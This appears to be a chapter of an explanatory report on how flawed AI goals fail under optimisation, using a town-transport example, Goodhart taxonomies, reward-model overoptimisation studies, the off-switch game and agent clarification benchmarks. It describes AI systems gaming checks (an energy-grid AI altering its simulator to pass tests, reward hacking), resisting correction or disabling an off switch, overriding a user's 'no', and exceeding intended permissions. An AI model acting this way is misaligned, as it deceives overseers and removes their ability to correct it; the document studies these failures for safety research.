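Wang and Huang also expect evaluations to miss more as AI systems gain tools, because pairs of tools can interact. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190. If the town's AI controls both crossings and timetables, a pedestrian may wait so long at a crossing that she misses a bus that now leaves exactly on time, even though each change looked fine on its own. Wang and Huang prove that the share of features covered by evaluation tends to zero unless spending on evaluation grows at least as fast as the square of the number of tools. The proof assumes that a fixed share of all pairs interact in ways that need a separate check, which may be too pessimistic if most tools affect only a few others.

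The most important exception is when an omitted feature rises along with a named one. Economists have studied this in the workplace. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores, which measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking. If effort on basic skills makes it harder for a teacher to work on thinking skills, a bonus for test scores drains effort from the latter. If work on one makes work on the other easier, the bonus helps both. Their formula for the best bonus starts with the quantity

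B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂),

where B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on basic skills and on thinking skills, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is the rate at which effort on the former displaces effort on the latter. The formula then scales this down to allow for the risk that imprecise test scores impose on the teacher. If the displacement does enough damage, the best bonus is zero or even negative. If the two kinds of teaching support each other, the rate is negative, so the subtraction becomes an addition and the best bonus is larger.

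A feature that a goal omits can improve along with one it names. The four-hour target that led some English hospitals to keep patients queuing in ambulances also seems to have saved lives. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, found that it cut the time affected patients spent in emergency departments by 21 minutes. Doctors treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them, and mortality fell by 14 per cent, although the target did not mention survival. The working-paper version (Gruber and colleagues, 2018) reports strongly suggestive evidence that the shorter waits saved lives and the extra admissions did not. Waiting is dangerous for very sick patients, so faster care and survival went together. It probably also helped that doctors care whether their patients live, which makes them a poor model for an AI that cares only about its target.

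Two features that have always risen together may stop doing so when an AI optimises for only one of them. Neth suggests that the first theorem helps to explain why, since the AI will use any way it can find to lower the omitted feature and put the freed resources towards the named one. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that this may first require a new technology. In its model, an AI maximises one part of human consumption and ignores another that people need to survive, such as fresh water or oxygen. People are safe as long as no technology can separate the two. Once one exists, the AI cuts the ignored part to its minimum, typically zero.

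The town's AI could treat road safety similarly. Crashes hold up traffic, so an AI that pursues reliable journeys will try to prevent them even though safety is not part of its goal. If it then discovers that fast recovery trucks keep traffic moving more cheaply than safer junctions do, it will buy the trucks instead of making the junctions safer.

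## Why small errors in a goal grow under strong optimisation

Suppose the council reads the survey again and adds quiet and access to the AI's goal. The goal now leaves nothing out, but its weights are slightly wrong. All four features should count equally, and the council gives speed and reliability a weight of 1.2 each and quiet and access 0.8 each. With the same 100 units of resources as before, the AI settles on about 5.9 each for speed and reliability and 3.9 each for quiet and access. True value rises from 18 at the start to 19.6, only 2 per cent below the maximum of 20, even though every weight was wrong by a fifth and the AI pursued the goal as hard as it could.

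So errors in a goal do not always grow. This one stays small because the town's options change smoothly. Near the best state, the loss of quiet and access from a bit more speed only slightly outweighs the benefit. The dangerous errors are small on average but large in a few places, because a wide enough search will find those places.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant sort Goodhart failures into four mechanisms, and each of them could occur in the town.

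In *regressional* Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus some noise, so choosing the option with the highest score favours options whose noise was lucky. Suppose the AI tries fifty bus timetables for a week each and keeps the most punctual one. That timetable is probably good, but it probably also benefited from luck, such as a week without roadworks, so its buses will probably be less punctual next month than they were in the trial.

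*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when the search leaves the range in which the measure tracked the goal. Traffic averages between 10 and 25 miles an hour in every town the AI has data on, and people in the faster towns like their transport better. The AI finds a layout that moves traffic through the centre at 50. Demski and Garrabrant consider this mechanism especially frightening because a weak search may show no sign of trouble.

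A measure can also rise and fall with the goal without causing it, which leads to *causal* Goodhart. For example, buses may be more reliable on routes with new shelters only because the council puts its new buses on the same routes. An AI that treats shelters as a sign of good service would build more of them without making the buses any more reliable.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires someone whose aims differ from the common goal. Suppose a haulage firm works out that the AI gives most attention to roads that residents call "unreliable", and asks its drivers to use that word in the survey about every road it would like the council to widen. The word then partly reflects where lorries go, instead of only where journeys go wrong. Early tests tend to miss this mechanism, and one reason is that the firm benefits from waiting until the council has finished its pilot.

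According to Demski and Garrabrant, the four types of Goodhart failure tend to appear in order as optimisation increases: regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial. A council that has learned to allow for lucky weeks has therefore dealt only with regressional failure.

### The optimiser's curse

Noise in an AI's estimates can do a lot of damage when some options are harder to judge than others. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example with ten options, which could be transport plans. Five plans are each worth 10, and the AI's estimates of them have a typical error (standard deviation) of 2. The other five are each worth −20, with a typical error of 100. Every estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. The AI picks the plan with the highest estimate.

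The best-looking good plan will have an estimate of about 12. A bad plan beats it if the AI overestimates the bad plan by more than 32. That is a third of the typical error, and an overestimate that large happens about 37 per cent of the time. The chance that none of the five bad plans beats it is 0.63 to the fifth power, or roughly 10 per cent, so the AI chooses a bad plan about nine times in ten. When it does, its estimate for that plan averages about 108. Choosing the highest estimate gives the town a plan worth about −17 on average, compared with −5 for choosing at random.

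This is the *optimiser's curse*. It gets worse as the number of options rises, since more options mean more chances of a large overestimate.

The standard remedy is to discount high estimates more heavily the less reliable they are. Suppose the AI knows that the plans' true values average −5 with a standard deviation of 15, and treats them as normally distributed. It should then lower an estimate of 108 with a typical error of 100 to about −2.5, but an estimate of 12 with a typical error of 2 only to 11.7. With this correction, the AI picks a good plan almost every time. But the correction works because the AI knows how large its errors are. Arbital points out that if the AI misjudges its errors for some plans, a wide search will tend to find those plans. And when every estimate is equally unreliable, the correction lowers the AI's expectations without changing which plan ranks highest.

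Yudkowsky coined the term *Goodhart's curse* for the combination of the optimiser's curse with Goodhart's law. If U is the AI's goal and V is people's true values, a powerful search for a high U will tend to land where U is higher than V, even if U is right on average. This can happen without the AI looking for loopholes, because a loophole, like real merit, can raise an option's score enough to put it at the top of the list.

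According to Arbital, nobody had yet convincingly written out the exact conditions under which options that exploit loopholes outscore options with real merit. It credits Garrabrant with a case where Goodhart's curse does little harm. If true value and error both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the option with the highest score is still the best choice, and it will probably be very good.

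Suppose that in the town, the true values of possible plans have a standard deviation of 1 and the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. On average, a plan's true value is then 80 per cent as far above the mean as its score. An officer who picks the top scorer of three plans gets one whose true value is about 0.8 above the mean, while an AI that picks the top scorer of ten million gets one about 4.7 above it. The score of the AI's plan overstates its true value by more than 1, so the council will be disappointed, but it should still want the AI to search all ten million.

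### Errors that are rare and large

A different kind of error reverses this advice. Suppose the score is exactly right except for one plan in a million, which scores 100 points too high because of a fault in the traffic model. Over all plans, this score has a correlation of 0.995 with true value, compared with 0.89 in the previous example, so by the usual test it is a much better measure. The officer with three plans will almost certainly never encounter the fault, but the AI with ten million will find about ten plans affected by it and choose the best of those. If the ten are otherwise ordinary, the chosen plan will have a true value of about 1.5, whereas with a perfect score the AI would have chosen a plan worth 5.3.

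El-Mhamdi and Hoang turn this into a general theory. They write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is an error that doesn't depend on G, and study what happens to G among the options with the very highest M. The result depends on the *tails* of the two distributions, meaning how quickly large values become rare. In a normal distribution they become rare very quickly. A value more than four standard deviations above the mean is about 700 times rarer than one more than two above it. In a power law, doubling the size always divides the chance of exceeding it by the same number, for example 8, so enormous values occasionally occur.

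| Goal | Error | What happens as the AI selects harder |
|---|---|---|
| Limited range | Exponential | The goal rises, then levels off |
| Normal | Normal | The goal keeps rising |
| Limited range | Power law | The goal rises, then falls back to the average of all options |
| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail | The measure remains an excellent guide |
| Power law | Power law with a much heavier tail | Higher scores go with lower true value |

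In the exponential case, further optimisation is useless but does no harm. With a heavy-tailed error it does harm, because among plans that score above a threshold, the worse ones can have higher average scores. For example, errors might follow a power law in which those larger than any given size average one and a half times that size. Among plans with a score above 10, a plan with a true value of 0 needs an error of at least 10, so its error and its score both average 15. A plan with a true value of 1 needs an error of only 9, so its error averages 13.5 and its score averages 14.5.

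For goals with a limited range and power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how selective it is safe to be. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting anything narrower than about the top half can backfire. At 0.99, the limit is the top 14 per cent, and safely selecting the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995. The limit is much looser when very good options also exist. In one of their calculations, where both the goal and the errors had heavy tails, selection became harmful only at about the top one in four million.

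They also simulated a recommendation system whose user gradually comes to like whatever it shows. The measure underestimated how fast this happens but was otherwise correct, and its correlation with the goal was 0.8. Among 100,000 versions of the system, the highest score on the goal was 56,539, but the version that scored highest on the measure reached only 986 on the goal. They present this as an illustration, not as evidence about real systems, though they suspect that feedback between an algorithm and its users often produces heavy tails.

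Even the worst case in the table only takes the AI back to an average option, because the error is assumed to be independent of the goal. In a real system, the error may depend on the goal. Suppose the traffic model counts a journey as taking no time if nobody can complete it. It will then overrate plans that cut people off, so the AI will pick something far worse than average. The woman in the sheltered housing is a mild case of this, because the AI's score improved when she gave up travelling.

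*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that errors are independent of the goal. Dependence changes little if the goal and the error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error. In this case, which the paper calls "benign", the correlation among top options shrinks towards zero, but the goal itself still rises without limit. The paper also constructs a heavy-tailed example in which large errors tend to occur where the goal is low, and strong selection drives the goal to its minimum. In this example, a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster, contrary to what the results for independent errors would suggest. Judging whether a goal is safe to maximise therefore requires knowing both how large its errors get and where they are large, and a correlation measured on ordinary plans shows neither.

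### A goal that is wrong about one outcome

Cross and colleagues ask how much a goal has to differ from people's values before maximising it can lead to the worst possible outcome. In their example, an AI sets two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach.

| Outcome | Value to people | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight on | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
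| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The AI agrees with people exactly on three of the four outcomes, but it will make the trains crash because it rates the crash highest. The theorem is that whenever people consider no outcome perfect, some catastrophic goal misjudges only one outcome. Twenty two-way switches have just over a million settings, so a goal could match people's values on 99.9999 per cent of them and still aim for a crash. If people do rate some outcomes as perfect, a catastrophic goal has to misjudge all of those as well, which gives designers some room for error. Designers have no such room when outcomes vary continuously, because some goal will pass even the strictest test of agreement and still have a narrow spike of high value at the outcome people value least.

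A similar theorem holds for goals with the wrong weights. For example, an AI running a restaurant might care about both the number of meals it serves and how satisfied the customers are. Some goal that rises with both will lead it to serve as many meals as it can and give up on satisfaction altogether. In general, for any state where the AI cannot improve one feature without worsening another, some goal that rises with every feature will lead it to that state. The theorem covers every possible way of trading features off, including absurd ones, but modest mistakes in the weights can have modest results, as in the town with weights of 1.2 and 0.8.

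These theorems all prove that a bad goal exists, but they don't show how likely it is. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the goal with the spike isn't a natural one. Estimating the danger would require knowing which errors training actually produces. It would be strange for training to make an AI indifferent between most things and people in a million cases, yet strongly prefer the single worst crash.

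A strong search can go wrong with less bad luck than that, however. If training leaves the AI overrating a few hundred of the million settings at random, it will choose the one it overrates most. That setting will hardly ever be the worst one, but it will be more or less arbitrary, and setting twenty switches arbitrarily on a busy railway is likely to make some trains collide. In such cases, the danger depends on how bad an arbitrary outcome is.

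### How much a safe goal must contain

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy assume that arbitrary outcomes are very bad and derive how much information about people's wishes a goal must contain for a highly capable AI to maximise it safely. In their comparison, a robot that acts at random falls over and lies there, useless but harmless, while a superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen goal rearranges the world to suit that goal, and hardly anything people value is likely to survive. They define a catastrophe as an outcome worse than some threshold between these two.

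The theorem gives a minimum number of bits, equal to the product of two factors. The first reflects how much information it takes to pick out a safe outcome. The second is 1/p, where p is the best chance a capable AI has of bringing about any particular outcome, averaged over the ways the world might turn out. This second factor arises because designers fix the goal before they know what will be possible. If the safe outcome they had in mind is out of reach, the goal also has to rank the alternatives correctly, and the alternatives to those.

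In the simplest version of the model, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Suppose that one outcome in a thousand is safe, that one in a billion turns out to be possible, and that designers would accept a safe result half of the time. The first factor is then about 4 bits and the second is a billion. Multiplying them shows that the goal must contain at least 4 billion bits of information about what people want, which would fit in half a gigabyte. Collecting all of it by asking people to choose between two answers would take at least 4 billion choices, because each choice supplies at most one bit. But a language model also learns a great deal about people's wishes from ordinary text, so it may be possible to obtain 4 billion bits.

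For an AI that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the list of alternatives might run to millions or billions. They also describe an AI that runs an energy grid and has to reduce outages and pass safety tests in a simulator. Since most outages are protective shutdowns, the AI loosens the limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that it still passes the tests. The theorem is about tricks that designers haven't yet seen, though they could rule out this one once they had seen it.

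The large numbers depend on the strong assumption that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. People's wishes don't fit this assumption. Someone who knows that residents hate a noisy street at two in the morning can be confident that they would hate it at three. The paper's second theorem puts outcomes of equal value into groups, and the paper argues that the required information would still be enormous because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. But the theorem still treats the groups as unrelated. Neither theorem allows for a simple rule such as "nobody should die", which settles the value of countless groups at once. The paper leaves other kinds of generalisation to future work. Until someone does that work, the result is best read as a warning about goals that capture people's wishes case by case.

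Arguments of this type may also prove too much. In an essay from his series on otherness and control, Joe Carlsmith points out that they place no obvious limit on which differences in values are fatal, and people's values differ too. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, agree about most everyday choices with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. Given unlimited power, the first group would fill the universe with bliss, while the second might prefer it empty. If every small difference matters that much under extreme optimisation, nobody could trust anyone else with the future, or even trust themselves after a book slightly changed their mind.

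Carlsmith does not accept that conclusion, and thinks many people would do far better with such power than an AI with an arbitrary goal. He concludes that someone needs to explain when and why pursuing a slightly wrong goal stops serving the right one. The work on tails is a partial answer. Two neighbours in the town may disagree about how much quiet is worth, but neither is likely to strongly favour a plan that cuts off the sheltered housing, whereas a formula fitted to survey data might give such a plan a very high score.

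### Reward models under pressure

Researchers can observe this effect in reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied it using versions of GPT-3, which are now long out of date. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores "gold". They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest score from the small reward model is kept.

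The small model's score kept going up, while the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the gold score closely followed the formula

R = d × (α − β × d),

where d measures how far the optimised answers have moved from the language model's original behaviour, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. For reinforcement learning, the logarithm of d replaces the d inside the bracket, which makes the decline more gradual. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to results with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

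They connect the two constants to the mechanisms described by Manheim and Garrabrant. Ordinary noise lowers α, so people get less improvement than the reward model's score indicates, but noise alone would not make the gold score fall. They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model can learn to favour length, and the language model then writes answers far longer than anyone wants.

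Larger reward models and more data raised the gold score and reduced its decline. A larger language model did not exploit the reward model any more than a smaller one. This is slight evidence against the idea that more capable systems always find more errors, although the test covered only two sizes.

Newer experiments find the same rise and fall, and add some detail about what controls it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its choices. They prove that in a simple model with normally distributed values, the achievable gain is at most

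σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

Here σ is the spread of true values, K is the limit on how far the system may move from its original behaviour (roughly the square of Gao and colleagues' d), M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation cannot raise this ceiling and risks exploiting errors in the reward model instead.

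More data raises the ceiling very slowly. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about 37 per cent. In the experiments, the highest gold score grew with the square root of log M, as predicted, though plain log M fitted almost equally well for the smallest reward model. A council that wanted to let its AI search much harder would need far more survey answers to justify it.

It would also need a good way to test what the AI has learned from them, and accuracy on a fixed set of examples may not be one. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge short stories, then used those judges to train other models to write them. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before choosing between two stories, while others just named the winner. The gold standard was a larger judge trained on Reddit votes, which agreed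 with 79 per cent of the votes left out of its training.

The judges that reasoned agreed with the gold standard on a fixed set of human stories more often than judges that only named the winner, but the writers trained by the reasoning judges reached a lower peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. In one run, training had raised a reasoning judge's accuracy from 60 to 83 per cent. The gold rating of the writer it trained, on a scale like the one used to rank chess players, reached 803 and then fell to 501. By that point, a writer trained by the original, less accurate judge had a rating of 542.

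The set-up may explain some of this result. The gold judge only named the winner, and it was trained in the same way as the other judges that did this, so it may make the same mistakes. A smaller follow-up with a different gold judge was inconclusive. But the fall from 803 to 501 is hard to reconcile with the idea that a more accurate judge is always safer to optimise against.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports similar declines in methods that train directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. Collecting fresh feedback and retraining the reward model slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before. Gao and colleagues had predicted roughly this pattern from their formula, in which going from one round of feedback to two helps as much as going from two to four.

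They also warned that their curves might not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which their own models were too weak to do. The language models in these two newer experiments had at most 8 billion parameters, so the experiments do not test that warning either.

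## What full confidence adds

A flawed goal does less damage when the AI pursuing it has a reason to stop and ask. Whether it has one depends on its *confidence in the goal*, the probability it assigns, or acts as if it assigns, to the goal being what people want. This is different from confidence about facts. The town's AI may be very unsure how many drivers will use a residential street once it opens, so it counts cars and runs a trial. But this uncertainty won't lead it to ask whether the residents want the traffic. Russell (2022) recalls in *If We Succeed* that AI researchers accepted in the 1980s that a machine would be uncertain about the state of the world and the effects of its actions, but still assumed it would know its objective perfectly.

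An AI can come to treat its goal as certain in three ways, and each needs a different repair.

Its designers may store the summary as a single score. Suppose that opening a street gains the town 10 points if "faster, more reliable journeys" is what residents really want there, and loses 60 if it isn't. If the survey suggests a 90 per cent chance that it is, the average is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60, or 3. An AI that receives only the 3 will open the street, with no sign of the one-in-ten chance of losing 60. Designers can fix this by keeping the possibilities separate. Russell accepts this kind of averaging when the machine cannot learn more about the objective, but not when it can.

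The designers may also have given the AI no way to represent doubt about whether journey time is the right goal. If every goal it can consider is some way of measuring journey time, letters about noise cannot lead it to conclude that quiet matters. It assigns that idea a probability of zero, and under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise a probability of zero. This AI needs a longer list of possible goals, including some that count quiet.

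Finally, the AI may start out uncertain and then settle on the wrong answer. It considers that quiet might matter to residents, finds that only 15 of 1,000 mentioned it, and concludes that the others don't care. A larger survey of the same kind would only make it more confident, so it needs a better way to interpret what residents don't mention.

### When asking is worth the cost

Before it opens the street, the AI could write to the people who live there. This costs 1 point in delay and effort. If they object, the AI leaves the street alone and avoids the loss of 60. With p as the chance that the summary is right,

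acting is worth 10p − 60(1 − p), and asking first is worth 10p − 1.

Asking is better whenever 60(1 − p) is more than 1, so the AI should ask unless it is more than 98.3 per cent sure.

| Chance that the summary is right | Act at once | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | −4 | 7 |
| 90% | 3 | 8 |
| 98.3% | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| 99% | 9.3 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 9 |

An AI that is 99 per cent sure it is right acts, and expects a payoff of 9.3. If its true chance of being right is 80 per cent, the expected payoff from acting is −4, whereas asking would have given it 7. Its arithmetic is correct, but it is poorly calibrated because its confidence is much higher than its chance of being right.

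The table doesn't show that full certainty is worse than 99 per cent because it removes the AI's caution when the stakes are high. If an AI that is 99 per cent sure stood to lose more than 100 points, it would still ask, so it becomes more careful as the stakes rise. An AI that is completely sure multiplies any loss by zero, so it wouldn't ask before moving a bus stop or even before demolishing the sheltered housing.

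Questions are also more worthwhile when one answer settles many decisions. Suppose the AI plans to open 100 streets, and the summary is either right about all of them or wrong about all of them. Asking one question loses 1 point but can prevent a loss of 6,000, so the AI should ask unless it is more than 99.98 per cent sure that the summary is right.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies similar reasoning to whether a machine will let people turn it off. A robot aims to do what is best for a human but doesn't know how much its planned action is worth to them. It can act at once and bypass the human, announce the action and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

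If the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, because the human stops the action only when it would do harm. Waiting is strictly better as long as the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, even if it is highly confident that the action is good.

A robot that is certain of the action's value has no such reason to wait. It does equally well either way if the human never makes mistakes, and better by going ahead if the human sometimes does. For example, if the town's AI is certain that opening a street is worth 10 points, and expects the council to refuse by mistake one time in twenty, waiting loses half a point on average. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) uses a different model and similarly concludes that if people are imperfectly rational, a machine will leave its off switch working only if it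 is uncertain about what they want.

Uncertainty is necessary in these models, but it may not be enough. When the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve, its incentive to wait is

σ² × s − |μ| × c.

Here μ is the robot's best estimate of the action's value, σ² is the variance of its belief, c is the chance that the human overrules the estimate, and s measures how much more readily the human permits an action as its value rises. If the variance is zero, only the loss from being overruled is left. If the human's decisions have little to do with the action's value, s is close to zero, and even a very uncertain robot should not wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler a big red off switch.

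In the game, the robot does the most good when its doubt matches the evidence, so designers cannot solve this problem by making an AI as doubtful as possible. Excess doubt does more harm when the robot has more options to choose from. If the town's summary were right 99.9 per cent of the time and the AI thought the figure was 80 per cent, it would ask about every street and lose nearly a point each time.

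The original game also assumes that the human knows what the action is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) covers cases where the human and the AI have different information. A rational AI always defers to a human who is better informed, and never to one who is less informed. When each knows something the other doesn't, giving the human more information may make the AI less willing to defer. The town is such a case, since the residents know what their street sounds like at night and the AI knows where the traffic will go.

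Stuart Russell, who helped to design the game, wants AI in general to be based on uncertainty about the objective. His *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* sets out three principles: a machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, it starts out uncertain about what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour, including commands, requests and even inaction. Fixed goals remain suitable where people can state what they want completely and correctly, as in a board game. Elsewhere, the machine should generally avoid changing things whose value to people it doesn't know. In the town, such an AI would treat "faster, more reliable journeys" as evidence of what residents want, and would leave the quiet street alone until it found out whether anyone minded a change.

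### When an uncertain AI still does not defer

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that an AI that is uncertain about people's preferences can still have good reason, by its own standards, to ignore them. In one example, an AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is therefore worth 40 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 90 per cent chance that Alice approves, and the booking is then worth 45 on average. Asking is therefore worth 40.5, only 0.5 more than booking without asking.

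That assumes Alice's answer is always right. She may be fooling herself or have a strategic reason to mislead Rob, or Rob may mishear her over a bad line. Once Rob expects a wrong answer more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, it does better to book without asking. Letting Rob hear the answer before deciding would not help. If answers are wrong 2 per cent of the time, a "no" from Alice still leaves a 16 per cent chance that she would like the hotel. Rob books anyway, because the hotel is worth 45 on average if she likes it and only −5 if she doesn't.

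The off-switch game was attractive because designers would not have to describe people's preferences correctly in advance. Neth points out that once answers can mislead the AI, its behaviour depends on its starting beliefs about those preferences, and those beliefs may be just as hard to get right.

An AI may also avoid learning. A well-known theorem shows that free information never makes a decision foreseeably worse, but it applies only to agents that maximise expected value and are certain that they will update their beliefs correctly. Exact updating takes too much computation to be practical in general, so a realistic AI could not have that certainty. An AI built to give extra weight to the worst case may avoid evidence because it could be misleading.

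Neth is right that deference is not guaranteed, though it is harder to say how often it would fail. The hotel is an unusually good case for ignoring people because the possible gain is nine times the possible loss, whereas in the town the possible loss is six times the gain. An AI that is 90 per cent sure of the summary should ask residents about the street unless they give the wrong answer more than a third of the time. If it is 97 per cent sure, it should ask only if they are wrong no more than 7 per cent of the time, so growing confidence also makes the AI quicker to dismiss what people tell it.

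Unreliable answers have already caused trouble in practice. *2.5-D Decomposition for LLM-Based Spatial Construction* (2026) describes an agent that builds structures from instructions that often omit the number of blocks. A guess with probability p of being right is worth 20p − 10 points, and a question with probability q of being answered correctly is worth 20q − 15. If answers were always right, the agent should ask unless more than 75 per cent of its guesses were right. About 65 per cent were, so it asks. But when it asked, "How many blocks should be in the stack?", 23 per cent of the answers were wrong because the language model answering could not identify the stack. At that rate, a question is worth 0.4 points and a guess is worth 3. The agent therefore includes the blocks' colour in its question so that the model can find the right stack.

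### How learning removes doubt

Yudkowsky's objection applies even if people's answers are reliable. Arbital states it in terms of three items:

- V is people's true values.
- T is the formal target that designers give the AI in the hope of capturing V.
- U is the AI's current estimate of T.

An AI that is unsure of its goal accounts for the possibility that U differs from T. Designers hope that it will be least sure where T differs from V, so that it is cautious where people need it to be. But learning only brings U closer to T. If the designers defined T wrongly, more evidence will make the AI surer of the wrong target and less cautious.

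The council might define T as whatever residents' journeys show they want. At first the AI has few records, so it has a reason to pay attention to residents' letters, which help it estimate which journeys they would make. Two years later it has a record of every journey in the town. The woman in the sheltered housing makes none, so by this definition she does not want to travel. She can write to say that she does, but her letter no longer gives the AI any information about T.

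In Arbital's more extreme example, designers define human values by reference to the human brain. A young AI, unsure what that implies, listens when people tell it not to kill the cat. Later it scans a brain in full detail and concludes that brains most want heroin. People shout "stop", but the AI has already settled what T is, so it learns nothing from the shouting.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* adds that an AI may resist correction before it has learned all this, because it expects to learn it. Imagine that the council reaches for the off switch while the AI is pursuing speed. The AI infers that the right goal is instead either quiet or access, with equal odds. A compromise between the two would score 50 whichever is right. The council knows which is right and would score 70 without the AI, so shutting down beats compromising. But the AI could score 95 by staying on and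 finding out which goal is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noticed this gap in their game, where the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. With other sources, the robot might disable its off switch, consult them and then decide for itself.

Giving the AI doubts it can never resolve does not solve the problem. If nothing people do counts as evidence about the goal, the AI has no reason to listen to them, and it will average the possibilities into one fixed goal. Doubt broad enough to cover every mistake in T might also stop the AI from acting at all. Its programmers would then be tempted to turn off the caution in cases that looked safe.

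In Astral Codex Ten's blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), Russell replies to these arguments. He objects that they depend on an AI whose starting beliefs rule out people's real values, which designers should never allow. Even if the beliefs did rule them out but included something very close, he adds, people might still get 99.9 per cent of the possible value, probably far more than they would achieve alone. He also thinks it is real progress to give a machine a method for finding people's values, just as writing an algorithm for square roots is better than guessing a root.

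Yudkowsky agrees that a method of learning values is probably much simpler to specify than the values themselves, but he expects any method people can currently state to settle on something far from true values. He also points out that an AI will stop asking once further evidence is not worth the effort of gathering, even if it is still uncertain. A perfect method would produce an AI that needed no correction, but that AI would not necessarily accept correction.

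Russell's 99.9 per cent describes how good the outcome is, not how closely the goal matches people's values. A goal can match those values on all but one of a million outcomes and still lead to the worst of them. The reply therefore assumes that the remaining error is harmless, which Yudkowsky disputes. However, Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for an AI that has learned almost everything it can, or that plans far enough ahead to protect itself until it has. The town's AI would have a reason to ask questions for years before it reached that point, and the council could use the time to correct T. Both this and a plan that Neth considers elsewhere, to switch an AI off once people notice that things are getting worse, would still depend on the AI accepting correction.

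### Whether current models ask

Agents built on language models do not usually calculate the value of asking a question, but researchers can observe whether they ask one when an instruction is unclear or incomplete. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) made versions of 48 computer tasks in which the goal, context or constraints were ambiguous or missing. They tested 20 combinations of a model and a *harness*, the software that manages the model's tools and the information it sees. When the goal was unclear, the share of runs that completed the task fell by 57 percentage points. When the constraints were unclear, completion fell by 2 points, but the share of runs that respected the intended constraints fell by 73 points.

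The agents are only partly to blame, because in some versions nobody had told them about the constraint. But the result resembles what happens in the town, where the AI finishes the job and harms whatever the instruction left out. The researchers also estimated that answering the agents' questions would have rescued some unfinished work but prevented few of the violations, presumably because agents that broke a constraint had seldom asked anything.

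Agents that search the web and write long reports behave similarly. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details such as the time period or the exact technical term from research questions. The answers met the original need less well, although their citations supported them about as well as before. The agents' searches relied less on the user's words and more on what the models had learned in training. The agents often failed to notice that something was missing, and when they did notice, they often carried on without asking.

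These experiments record whether an agent asks, not how sure it is about what the user wants, so they are only indirect evidence about calibration. *AgentAbstain* (2026) provides slightly more direct evidence. In five of its cases, the instruction contained a verb with two quite different meanings, such as "finalize", which could mean saving a document or sending it. No model pointed out the ambiguity in any of them, though some happened to choose the less risky meaning, which the paper calls "safety-by-luck". Claude Opus 4.7 went too far in one case and asked for unnecessary clarification in another, so it did not always err by asking too little. These cases are too few to show how common either error is. In 2026, AI laboratories also reported incidents in which their own agents treated routine instructions as permission to do more than anyone had intended.

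The software around a model affects how often it asks the user questions. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found that one small model asked three times as often in one harness as in another, possibly because the first gave it a dedicated tool for asking. When coding agents in the study stopped without acting, they asked a question or left the task undone without saying why, and almost never refused outright.

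Training helps too. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) attributes the problem partly to developers training language models mainly to answer questions, not to judge when to ask one. According to *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), telling a model to ask is not enough. In the paper's experiments, models prompted this way either asked about everything or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Li, Wu and Meng instead reward a model both for asking at the right time and for asking questions whose answers make the correct response more likely. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that an agent trained to clarify asked questions about 86 per cent of vague instructions, and judged correctly whether to ask in 84 per cent of all cases, including those with clear instructions.

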